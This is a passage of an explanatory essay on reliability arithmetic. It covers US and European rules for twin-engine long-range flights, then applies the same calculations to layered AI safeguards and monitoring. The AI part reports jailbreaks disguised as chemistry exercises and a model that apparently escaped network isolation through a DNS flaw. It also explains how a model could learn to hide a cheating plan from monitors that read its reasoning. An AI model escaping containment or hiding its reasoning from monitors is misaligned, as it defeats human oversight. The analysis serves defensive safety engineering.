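US rules set a maximum engine shutdown rate for each range of diversion times, so a regulator can check compliance by counting shutdowns and engine hours. Airlines do not have to calculate the probability of losing both engines. If the engines become less reliable or a new weakness appears, the FAA can shorten the permitted diversion time or order changes that make losing both engines less likely.

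### The rates that US rules require

One set of shutdown limits applies to the world fleet of a particular aircraft and engine combination. CustomsMobile's *Appendix K to Part 25*, a copy of the design rule checked in September 2026, gives a maximum of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for approval up to 120 minutes, 0.02 up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. The corresponding limits for each airline's own ETOPS aircraft are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, according to CustomsMobile's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, a copy checked in February 2026. An airline that exceeds its limit must review its whole operation for common causes and systemic errors, and report to the FAA within 30 days.

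The table shows the risk at each rate, calculated with the short formula, 2λ²t. The last row uses 330 minutes, a limit the FAA has approved for the Boeing 787.

| Diversion time | World-fleet limit per 1,000 engine hours | Implied risk per flight hour | Airline's review threshold per 1,000 engine hours | Implied risk per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 | 10 × 10⁻⁹ |
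| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.03 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

At 120 minutes, the implied risk for the world fleet equals the FAA's 1985 limit, which is more than three times EASA's target of 3 × 10⁻⁹. At 180 minutes, it is just below that target. At 330 minutes, it is slightly above EASA's stricter target of 10⁻⁹, but the short formula overstates the risk on flights of ordinary length. Including the factor (1 − t/T) gives a risk of 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ for a 15-hour flight.

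The FAA intends the limit of 0.05 to be temporary. ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, reproduces the rule for fleets already in service. That rule lowers the 120-minute limit to 0.02 once every ETOPS operator has made the fixes required for approval. The implied risk then falls to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, about a sixth of its starting value. American Airlines had complained that this reduction had no timeline, and the rule still ties it to the fixes instead of a date.

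The airline thresholds allow 2.25 times the calculated risk of the world-fleet limits at 180 minutes, and four times the risk beyond 180 minutes. The FAA explains that the thresholds are higher because the full review begins only after the airline's normal reliability programme has failed to keep the rate down. To obtain approval, an airline must show that it can achieve and maintain the world-fleet rate, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix P to Part 121*. An airline approved for 180 minutes could therefore start at a rate of 0.02 and rise to 0.03 before it had to carry out a full review, although it must investigate every shutdown.

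The limited 207-minute allowance in the North Pacific also uses the 180-minute rate of 0.02, which implies a risk of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. European regulators and Airbus asked for 0.01 instead. The FAA refused because it considered these essentially 180-minute operations, since airlines may use the allowance only when the normal airports within 180 minutes are unavailable. That is reasonable for the average risk over many flights, but on a flight that uses the allowance, the calculated risk at the maximum rate is nearly three times EASA's target for diversions above 180 minutes.

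### Why the shutdown rate does not decide alone

The FAA has treated statistics as a complement to engineering judgement since 1985, and EASA says that exceeding the target rate may not in itself trigger action. In 2007 the FAA promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. The airline first investigates and proposes corrections. If further shutdowns suggest the corrections are not working, the FAA considers intervening. It may reduce the diversion time or withdraw the approval if it finds a common cause or systemic problem in the airline's ETOPS programme.

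The cause of the shutdowns matters because λ counts them all equally. Suppose one fleet has had ten shutdowns from a faulty warning light, and another has had three from cracked turbine blades. The first fleet has the higher rate, but replacing the light may solve its problem. In the second fleet, the engine still running during the next diversion may also have cracked blades.

The FAA also uses judgement when it grants an approval. In its draft rule, it gave the world-fleet rates as approximate figures. In the final rule, it made them maximums but added the words "unless otherwise approved by the FAA" because a small fleet might slightly exceed the limit by chance.

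Judgement can also make the outcome stricter. If a fleet's rate is too high but none of the individual causes is unsafe, the FAA can treat the rate as an unsafe condition and order several fixes at once. The engine maker General Electric objected that this contradicted an FAA circular under which a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight cycle (one take-off and landing) was not unsafe. The FAA replied that the circular was only advisory and set general policy for engines in all types of operation.

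General Electric's figure would be a poor limit for ETOPS. If it is a rate per engine, an aircraft making eight-hour flights could have up to 0.025 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and one making two-hour flights could have up to 0.1. At a rate of 0.1, the calculated risk for a given diversion would be 25 times the risk at 0.02.

The design rule gives the shutdown rate too much influence in one respect. A manufacturer seeking approval based on service experience must normally show an effective fix for the cause of every shutdown and every loss of thrust control. CustomsMobile lists three exceptions: the manufacturer cannot determine the cause, a fix is not technically feasible, or the world-fleet rate is already at or below 0.02 (0.01 for approval beyond 180 minutes). The last exception is a weakness when a fault could stop both engines, because a low λ does not guarantee a low shared-cause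 fraction, β. The FAA can still order a fix for such a fault, but it would have to recognise the danger without a high shutdown rate as a warning.

A new aircraft may have too little service history to give a reliable shutdown rate. One route to approval combines extensive testing with only 15,000 engine hours in service. At a true rate of 0.02, the limit for 180 minutes, a fleet would have about a three in four chance of no shutdowns in that time. Even at 0.1, five times the limit, the chance of no shutdowns would be more than one in five. The FAA therefore relies on the manufacturer's tests and on evidence that it has corrected faults from earlier designs.

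### One shutdown at a small airline

In ICAO's *Module 7 Practical Exercise* (2019), part of a training workshop, trainees decide whether an engine shutdown at an imaginary airline, EDTO Airways, counts towards the airline's shutdown rate. It does, and it puts the airline over its threshold for a 180-minute diversion time. The airline therefore has 30 days to send the authority a report of its investigation and any corrective action.

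With the US threshold of 0.03, an airline with four twins would be in this position after one shutdown. If each aircraft flies ten hours a day, the fleet logs 29,200 engine hours a year, and

1 / 29,200 = 0.034 per 1,000 engine hours.

A fifth aircraft would bring the rate down to 0.027, and the same shutdown would not trigger a full review.

The FAA gives a similar example with ten aircraft. One shutdown in a year gives that fleet a rate of 0.014, which is above the world-fleet limit of 0.01 for diversions beyond 180 minutes but below the airline's own threshold of 0.02. A second shutdown within twelve months would raise the rate to 0.027, above the airline's threshold. The higher airline thresholds therefore allow for one chance shutdown in a fleet of ten aircraft, but not in a fleet of four.

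A single shutdown is weak evidence of how well the four-aircraft airline maintains its engines. If its true rate were an excellent 0.01, it would still have a 25 per cent chance of at least one shutdown in any year. If its true rate were 0.03, the chance would be 58 per cent, so it would be only a little over twice as likely to cross the threshold. A year without shutdowns is weak evidence too, since the airline would have a 23 per cent chance of one even if its true rate were 0.05.

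An airline with 100 such aircraft would need 22 shutdowns in a year to exceed 0.03. At a true rate of 0.01, the chance of at least 22 is roughly 1 in 100,000, so a regulator could be confident that the true rate had risen. Both airlines face the same threshold and 30-day deadline, but exceeding the threshold is strong statistical evidence only for the large one.

For the small airline, the useful part of the report is the cause. An oil leak after the same mechanic had serviced both engines would be alarming, while a bird strike would show nothing about the airline's mechanics, yet both would add the same amount to the rate. The rate also responds slowly to a successful fix, because a shutdown in June stays in the twelve-month average until the following June. The FAA says it will take into account that a small fleet may need up to a year to get back below its limit.

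### Shorter diversions for the Trent 1000

In April 2018 the FAA cut the maximum diversion time for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The aircraft had the Package C version of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engine. The FAA imposed the limit through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Nine days later, it replaced that directive with one containing updated limits from Boeing.

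The replacement, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), explains the problem. Several of these engines had failed over the previous year because of broken blades and seals, and inspectors found cracked blades in many others. Rolls-Royce then discovered that at high thrust, and at certain temperatures and altitudes, the airflow could make one row of compressor blades vibrate at its natural frequency. The vibration caused fatigue damage that could build up until a blade broke and the engine stopped.

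During a diversion, the surviving engine on these aircraft would run for hours at maximum continuous thrust, under the conditions that damaged its blades. If the blades had already cracked, the engine would be even more likely to fail before landing.

The danger therefore came from Mr, the shutdown rate of the surviving engine. The Trent 1000 shows that high thrust can greatly raise this rate in an engine with a particular defect, even if engine manufacturers are right that it barely does so in the average engine. Years of ordinary flights might not reveal such a defect, because crews rarely hold maximum continuous thrust for hours.

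The FAA's explanation gives no value for Mr, so one cannot calculate the risk before and after the change, but the effect of the shorter limit is easier to estimate. If the surviving engine had a constant failure rate, cutting the longest diversion from 330 minutes to 140 would make it about 2.4 times less likely to fail during that diversion. But fatigue damage accumulates, so the failure rate probably rises the longer the engine runs at high thrust. If the rate rose in proportion to time, the chance of failure would grow with the square of the diversion time, and the same cut would reduce it by a factor of 5.6. The reduction is larger in this case because the shorter limit removes the hours when the engine is most likely to fail.

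According to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018), the problem affected about 262 aircraft and 21 operators worldwide. The FAA and EASA let aircraft keep their unrestricted ETOPS approval if both engines had new or refurbished blades, but only until those blades had flown 300 cycles. This fits the explanation, because fresh blades have accumulated little damage. Both engines had to qualify because either might have to power the aircraft to an airport alone.

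In January 2019 the FAA extended ETOPS limits to another version of the engine, Package B (Federal Register, 2019). The vibration was less severe in that version, but the FAA still considered it unsafe. Some 787s could fly with a different version on each wing, and the limits for both versions applied to those aircraft.

The maintenance rule also addresses the strain on the surviving engine. Airlines must track signs of deterioration and keep enough margin in rotor speed and exhaust temperature for a prolonged diversion on one engine. This monitoring can detect general wear, but a small crack in a compressor blade may not affect either reading.

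### Separating maintenance on the two engines

Shorter diversions do little to reduce the risk from a maintenance mistake repeated across engines, like the missing seals on all three engines of Eastern Flight 855. Regulators instead restrict how airlines service the engines.

Under the US maintenance rule, an airline that flies twins under ETOPS may not work on the same or substantially similar critical systems during one maintenance visit if a mistake could make a system fail. If the airline cannot avoid this, it must use a different technician for each system, or have a second qualified person directly supervise one technician doing both. In either case, a qualified person must test the work on the ground, and in flight where the airline's programme requires it.

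Suppose a technician makes a particular serious mistake on one engine in 10,000. If the same technician services both engines, and half the time repeats the mistake on the second engine, both engines have the fault on one aircraft in 20,000. If two technicians work independently, both engines have it on only one aircraft in 100 million. The number of faulty engines is the same in both cases, so separating the work reduces β without necessarily changing λ.

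Two technicians are not fully independent, however. They may follow the same incorrect manual or take the wrong part from the same bin, so the tests are important. An airline may do the in-flight test on a passenger flight, provided the crew completes it before the aircraft enters the ETOPS part of the route. A test that ends by then should catch a fast leak, but it could miss a slow one like those on the Malaysia Airlines 777.

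The rule does not prevent a mistake on one engine from leading to a double loss, as happened on Air Transat Flight 236.

The rule also covers only twin-engine aircraft, so it would not have applied to Flight 855. In 2007 the FAA decided not to extend the ETOPS maintenance requirements to aircraft with three or four engines, because it considered their engines sufficiently reliable and redundant. That argument is weak for maintenance errors, since one mechanic can repeat a mistake on three engines as easily as on two.

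### Keeping suspect engines apart

Regulators can also prevent an aircraft from flying with two engines that have the same weakness. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) followed an incident on a 787 with General Electric GEnx-1B engines. At 20,000 feet in icing conditions, ice apparently broke away from only part of one engine's fan. The unbalanced fan blades rubbed against the parts around them and damaged the engine so badly that the crew could not restart it.

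The other engine, an older version, flew through the same ice with only minor damage and kept running. Many 787s had the newer version on both wings, and the FAA feared that similar ice could destroy both engines.

The FAA ordered airlines to modify or replace at least one engine on each of those aircraft before 1 October 2016. The order affected 176 aircraft at 29 airlines, and the FAA estimated that the industry would need at least 150 days to modify one engine on each. Meanwhile, crews had to follow a revised procedure for clearing ice from the fan. An aircraft could not depart unless at least one ice detector and one engine anti-ice indication were working.

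The airlines could have done the same amount of work by modifying both engines on 88 aircraft and neither engine on the other 88. Either plan would leave 176 vulnerable engines in service, with about the same number of single shutdowns, so a regulator looking only at λ would see no difference between them. But if 88 aircraft still had two vulnerable engines, the risk of a double loss from this cause would fall only by about half. The FAA's choice, modifying one engine on every aircraft, was clearly better because it would nearly eliminate that risk, assuming the modified engine coped with ice as well as the older version had.

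In February 2018 EASA faced a similar problem with Pratt & Whitney's PW1100G engines on the Airbus A320neo family. Several had shut down in flight or forced crews to abandon take-offs. Investigators did not yet know the root cause, but early findings linked the problem to engines with a modified part in the high-pressure compressor. AIN's *Pratt Tackling New GTF Problem On A320neos* (2018) reported 43 such engines on 32 aircraft, with 11 aircraft having two each.

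EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) required airlines to stop ETOPS flights within one flight cycle on any aircraft with a suspect engine. Within three flight cycles, they had to stop flying any aircraft with two suspect engines, even close to airports.

The formula shows why both restrictions made sense. If the engines have different shutdown rates, λ₁ and λ₂, either may fail first, and the risk on a long flight is

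λ₁ × λ₂t + λ₂ × λ₁t = 2λ₁λ₂t

EASA published no shutdown rate for the suspect engines. For illustration, suppose ordinary engines shut down 0.01 times per 1,000 hours and suspect ones ten times as often.

| Engines on the aircraft | Risk per flight hour, 1-hour diversion | Risk per flight hour, 3-hour diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One ordinary, one suspect | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
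| Two suspect | 20 × 10⁻⁹ | 60 × 10⁻⁹ |

An aircraft with one suspect engine would meet EASA's target of 3 × 10⁻⁹ if it stayed within an hour of an airport, but not on a three-hour diversion. An aircraft with two suspect engines would miss the target in both cases. The table's figures apply only if the engines fail independently, so the risk with two suspect engines would be even higher if something could trigger the fault in both at once.

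On these numbers, an aircraft with two suspect engines an hour from an airport is more dangerous than one with a single suspect engine on a three-hour diversion. Yet EASA gave airlines more time to separate two suspect engines than to take an aircraft with one off ETOPS routes, and it gave no reason. An airline can take an aircraft off ETOPS routes by changing its schedule, but separating two engines means changing one of them, so EASA may have wanted to allow time to fly the aircraft to a base where mechanics could do the work.

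## Setting up the same calculation for layered AI safeguards

Companies that offer AI assistants also rely on redundancy. They put several safeguards around one model, so that a harmful answer reaches a user only if more than one safeguard fails. The arithmetic for two engines applies to these safeguards too, but some of its inputs have no good counterpart, and a safeguard can stop working without anybody noticing.

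### Three safeguards on one assistant

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for help making a weapon that could kill many people. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. If the model answers anyway, a separate program, called a filter, reads the answer before the user sees it and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Finally, employees review suspicious conversations and can close the user's account.

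*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version for an imaginary developer. It adds a filter on incoming requests, identity checks that make it hard for a banned user to open a new account, and payments to people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards.

Each layer can fail in two ways. A working filter may misjudge a harmful answer and let it through; the share of harmful cases that a safeguard fails to stop is its miss rate. The filter may also stop working, perhaps because a software update has disconnected it, and then every answer passes until someone repairs it. Such an outage resembles an engine shutdown, but a miss by a working filter has no close equivalent in an engine.

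Human review adds protection only if the reviewers read some conversations that the filter did not flag. Suppose they read a random 5 per cent of those conversations and recognise four-fifths of the harmful ones they read. Review then catches 4 per cent of what the filter missed, so the miss rate for review is 96 per cent. Reviewers also see these conversations only after the user has received the answer.

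The monitoring system OpenAI uses for its own research has a similar limit. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators can dismiss false alarms, but they cannot catch what the detectors miss unless something else alerts them. The calculations below therefore use two layers, the refusal training and the filter.

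### Finding counterparts for the inputs

| Twin-engine airliner | Layered AI safeguards | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown rate λ | Miss rate per harmful request, and outages per hour | Developers' own tests, with no common definition |
| Engine hours | Number of harmful requests, and hours in service | Hours in service, but only estimates of harmful requests |
| Diversion time t | Time until someone finds the fault and makes the system safe | Stated goals from an hour to a month |
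| Safety target | Accepted rate of harm | Mostly descriptions in words |
| Shared-cause fraction β | Share of one layer's failures that also defeat the other | A few recent measurements |
| World-fleet record | None | None |

A developer can make a system safe by repairing the fault or by switching the system off, which is the equivalent of landing. OpenAI can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

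Deciding to give the order takes longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. That makes t about an hour. Clymer and colleagues allow their imaginary developer a month, about 720 times as long, because they consider novices who would need weeks or months of help to cause a disaster. Both periods begin only when a person or program notices a problem.

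The safety target is harder to carry over to AI. EASA could derive its limit of three in a billion flight hours from a record of fatal accidents, but there is no such record for AI misuse on a comparable scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but that definition sets no limit on how often such harm may happen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for developers to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". Clymer and colleagues come closest to an aviation target. They use a threshold T for the expected harm, which could be a number of deaths per year, but leave the developer to choose its value.

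The most serious gap is that AI safeguards have no equivalent of aviation's world-fleet record. Regulators can pool every shutdown of an engine type because all airlines count shutdowns the same way. AI developers have no agreed definition of a safeguard failure and no shared count of failures. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep key information to themselves.

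Even full disclosure would not produce a record as good as the one for engines. An answer that the safeguards wrongly let through usually leaves no trace, so developers would undercount the failures. The safeguards also change quickly. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the model and its filters every 24 hours, whereas EASA normally wants a year of service from a new engine type. Last month's failure record may therefore be of little use for estimating how often today's filter fails.

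### The calculation per request

Suppose the model wrongly answers 1 in 100 harmful requests, and the filter misses 1 in 100 harmful answers. If the two layers fail independently, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

An assistant that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day would then give about one harmful answer every ten days. With only one of the layers, it would give ten a day. The combined miss rate for any number of independent layers is the product of their separate miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this formula because, in AI security, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

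The second 1/100 should be the filter's miss rate on harmful answers that got past the refusal training, which may be unusually hard to recognise. For instance, if a user disguised the request as a chemistry exercise, the answer would look like one too. If the filter misses 1 in 10 of those answers, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000, even though the filter still misses only 1 in 100 harmful answers in general.

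Unlike aviation regulators, developers can test the combined rate directly. If one layer catches about 300 test requests without a miss, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. To be as confident that both layers together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 requests without a miss, which an automated test could send in a short time. Developers therefore have much less reason to rely on multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, as long as the test requests resemble those real users will send.

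Real users can also try again. At a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who sends 10,000 different harmful requests has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer if the outcomes are independent. A person who finds a wording that works can reuse it, and the miss rate for that wording may be close to one. The average miss rate over a set of test requests does not measure the risk from such a person.

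### The calculation per hour

For outages, the aviation formula 2λ²t applies almost unchanged. Suppose each layer goes out of action once in 1,000 hours, and the developer notices at once and takes an hour to repair it. The rate of losing both is then

2 × (1/1,000 per hour)² × 1 hour = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or once in 57 years for an assistant that runs all the time. The factor (1 − t/T) is unnecessary because the assistant has no departure or arrival.

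An aircraft needs thrust throughout the flight, so losing both engines is an emergency in itself. Losing both safeguards does harm only if a harmful request arrives before one of them is working again, so the risk depends on how long these outages last as well as how often they happen. With one-hour repairs, both safeguards are out together for half an hour on average. At 1,000 harmful requests a day, about 20 would get through in that time.

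### Faults that nobody notices

The calculation above assumed that the developer notices each outage at once. Pilots can tell when an engine fails because the thrust drops, the aircraft pulls to one side and the instruments show the failure. But a disconnected filter may give no sign, because the assistant keeps answering. Users may even find it more helpful, since the filter no longer blocks harmless answers by mistake.

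A developer can look for such faults by sending test requests that a working layer ought to stop. Suppose it tests both layers once a week and immediately repairs any fault it finds. The test interval, τ, is 168 hours. By the end of the week each layer has failed with a probability of about λτ, so both have failed with a probability of about (λτ)². Dividing by the length of the week gives the rate per hour:

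(λτ)² / τ = λ²τ = (1/1,000)² × 168 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The assistant would lose both layers about once every eight months instead of once in 57 years. (The approximation is slightly pessimistic here, because λτ is 0.168 and therefore not very small. The exact rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.)

The gaps also last much longer, since nobody repairs anything until the next test.

| How the developer learns of a fault | Rate of losing both layers, per hour | Average length of the gap | Share of time with neither layer |
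|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers: at once, repair takes 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One layer: at once; the other: weekly test | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | About 1 hour | 1 in 12,000 |
| Both layers: weekly test | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | About 56 hours | Just under 1 in 100 |

Double outages are 84 times as frequent with weekly testing as with immediate detection, but the total time without any protection is more than 8,000 times as long. In a year, the assistant would have neither layer for about three days with weekly testing, compared with half a minute with immediate detection.

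Combining outages with the miss rates gives the overall share of harmful requests that succeed. If outages are detected immediately, the share is about 1 in 8,300, slightly worse than the 1 in 10,000 for two layers that never go out of action. If outages are found only by weekly tests, it is about 1 in 100, which is about the same as for a single layer that always works.

Testing daily would make double outages about seven times rarer and cut the time without protection by a factor of more than 40. Testing the two layers half a week apart, instead of on the same day, would cut that time by more than a third without any extra tests. An alarm on only one layer would just halve the rate of double outages, but it would shorten them from days to about an hour.

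A test finds only the kinds of faults it is designed to detect. On 20 September 2026, according to IT之家, a model that OpenAI was training got past the company's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. It exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The flaw presumably existed before the model used it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. This makes τ very short, but only for weaknesses that those models can find.

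A layer may also be missing from part of a system. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. A low failure rate in the monitoring software would not have helped in the runs it didn't cover.

### How published work combines layers

Much of the recent work on combining safeguards takes the form of safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can include a calculation but does not have to.

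The example by Clymer and colleagues does include one, though it never multiplies the layers' miss rates. The imaginary developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and records how long each member takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The red team faces the refusal training and the filters together, so a weakness common to both will affect the result if the red team finds it. The developer therefore doesn't need to argue that the layers are independent.

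The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would disrupt the main test. In the main test, the developer tells red-team members when they would have lost an account and adds the time it would take to get a new one, which a second red team measures. This assumes that replacing an account takes about as long for one kind of attacker as for another, which is a much weaker assumption than independence between the layers.

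The result is a delay, which the developer combines with experts' estimates of how long people would keep trying, how many attempts there would be in a year and how much damage a success would do, to estimate the expected harm. Suppose a successful attempt takes 60 days with an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another 40. If half of those who start would persist for 60 days but only a tenth for 100, the safeguards prevent four-fifths of the successes. The developer then subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist and compares the difference with the threshold T.

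Clymer and colleagues also simulate a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once, which amounts to setting β to one. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month can act in time. They say a month would be too slow if an attacker could cause a disaster within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

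Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from methods engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They ask assessors to trace how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm in society, and to estimate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They do not multiply the failure rates of components to get the total. Multiplying would widen the bands considerably. If each of two independent layers misses between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the combined rate could be from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000.

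The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, argues for layered safeguards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the 2026 edition's "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which each layer has holes but the others can cover them. The layers include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking its use after release. The diagram does not quantify the holes or establish that they are in different places. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that "multiple independent and overlapping layers" may be advisable, which treats independence as a goal. It also warned that layers are unlikely to be enough on their own.

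On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the three main layers as alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines give no failure rates for these layers that could be multiplied together.

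OpenAI does not argue that the layers are independent either, but one of its guidelines would help to keep them independent. The automated programs that grade a model during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they did, they might penalise the model for writing down a plan to cheat, and it could learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Alignment training would then have weakened the monitoring, which relies on reading that reasoning. Like the rule against one mechanic working on both engines, the guideline helps to stop a mistake in one layer from spreading to the next.

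According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another guideline is that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set period. This limits the response time even if the person on call is asleep, although the monitoring must still raise the alert.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) does multiply the failure probabilities of safety techniques. It gives a single technique a failure probability of 0.01, and several independent ones a joint failure probability of 0.0000000001, which corresponds to five techniques that each fail 1 time in 100. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper later questions whether real techniques are independent. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If only 1 in 100 of the first technique's failures had a cause that also defeated the other four, the joint probability would be about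 1 in 10,000, a million times higher.

### The case against such numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues object to applying the traditional arithmetic to AI. An assessor can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but modern AI models do not divide into parts like that. This is a strong objection to calculating a model's reliability from its internal parts. It is a weaker objection to treating a model and its filter as two components, because a developer can run each separately and count what it misses.

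They also point out that AI systems change, through further training and new releases, so a failure rate soon goes out of date. Engines change too, through wear and modifications, but much more slowly. A filter that changes every day would need new tests almost as often.

Their most serious objection is that an AI system can discover new ways to fail. A capable model can probe one barrier after another until it gets through, and so can a human attacker, whereas a failed engine doesn't search for weaknesses in the other one. The chance of failure then depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, and no single λ describes it. Clymer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the time an attacker needs, but their answer still requires a red team at least as good as the real attackers.

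They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right for comparing arrangements of safeguards, but much less so for claiming that a system meets a target of one in a million. With weekly testing, double outages are τ/2t times as frequent as with immediate detection, which is 84 times in the example. The outage rate λ cancels out of that ratio, so as long as outages are rare and independent, a developer can justify an alarm or more frequent tests without knowing λ.

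## Measuring how often AI safeguards fail together

In the earlier example, two layers each miss 1 in 100 harmful cases. The rate at which both miss depends on the filter's conditional miss rate, or its miss rate on answers that got past the refusal training. Developers need to measure this conditional rate.

Suppose 10 per cent of the refusal training's misses have a cause that also defeats the filter, and the filter misses 1 in 100 of the rest. Its conditional miss rate is

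0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

and the share of harmful requests that get past both layers is 0.01 × 0.109, or about 1 in 900.

The 10 per cent corresponds to the shared-cause fraction β for engines. It is far higher than the rough estimate of 1 in 800 or 900 for airliners, but it is still a reasonable guess. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an older survey of redundant equipment in which β ranged from 7 to 40 per cent, though the data were scanty. Over that range, two layers that each fail 1 time in 100 would fail together between 1 time in 1,300 and 1 time in 250.

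### Why hard requests get past both layers

Some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others, so two layers can fail together even if neither affects the other and no single fault affects both. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, works out the size of this effect for programs developed separately to do the same task. Engineers had hoped that such programs would rarely fail on the same input.

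In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For any one input the programs fail independently, so two of them both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Simple multiplication gives only the first term and leaves out the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The variance cannot be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as multiplication predicts. Multiplication gives the correct rate only if every input is equally hard.

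Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60 per cent chance. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26,

slightly more than the 0.25 expected from independent coins.

The difference is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few inputs. In every row of the next table, each layer misses 1 in 100 harmful requests on average.

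| How each layer's misses are spread | Conditional miss rate | Requests that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| It misses every kind of request 1% of the time | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| It misses a tenth of requests 10% of the time, and the rest never | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| It misses 2% of requests half the time, and the rest never | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| It misses 1% of requests every time, and the rest never | 100% | 1 in 100 |

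A developer who tested each layer separately would get the same result in all four cases. Adding more layers of the same kind would not help much. If the same 2 per cent of requests get past each layer half the time, a third layer reduces the combined failure rate only from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. Multiplying the three layers' separate failure rates would give 1 in a million.

The airline fleet in which a tenth of the aircraft had poorly maintained engines was a case of the same effect.

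Even moderate variation in difficulty across inputs can matter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. Two such programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A system that took the majority answer of several such programs would need seventeen of them to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these difficulty figures because nobody had yet measured any.

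Littlewood's explanation is that if one program has failed, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. The request disguised as a chemistry exercise is an example of a hard input.

### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same pool, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different methods of development. Each method then has its own difficulty for every input, θ_A and θ_B, and a covariance replaces the variance:

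P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for B, and joint failures are rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently.

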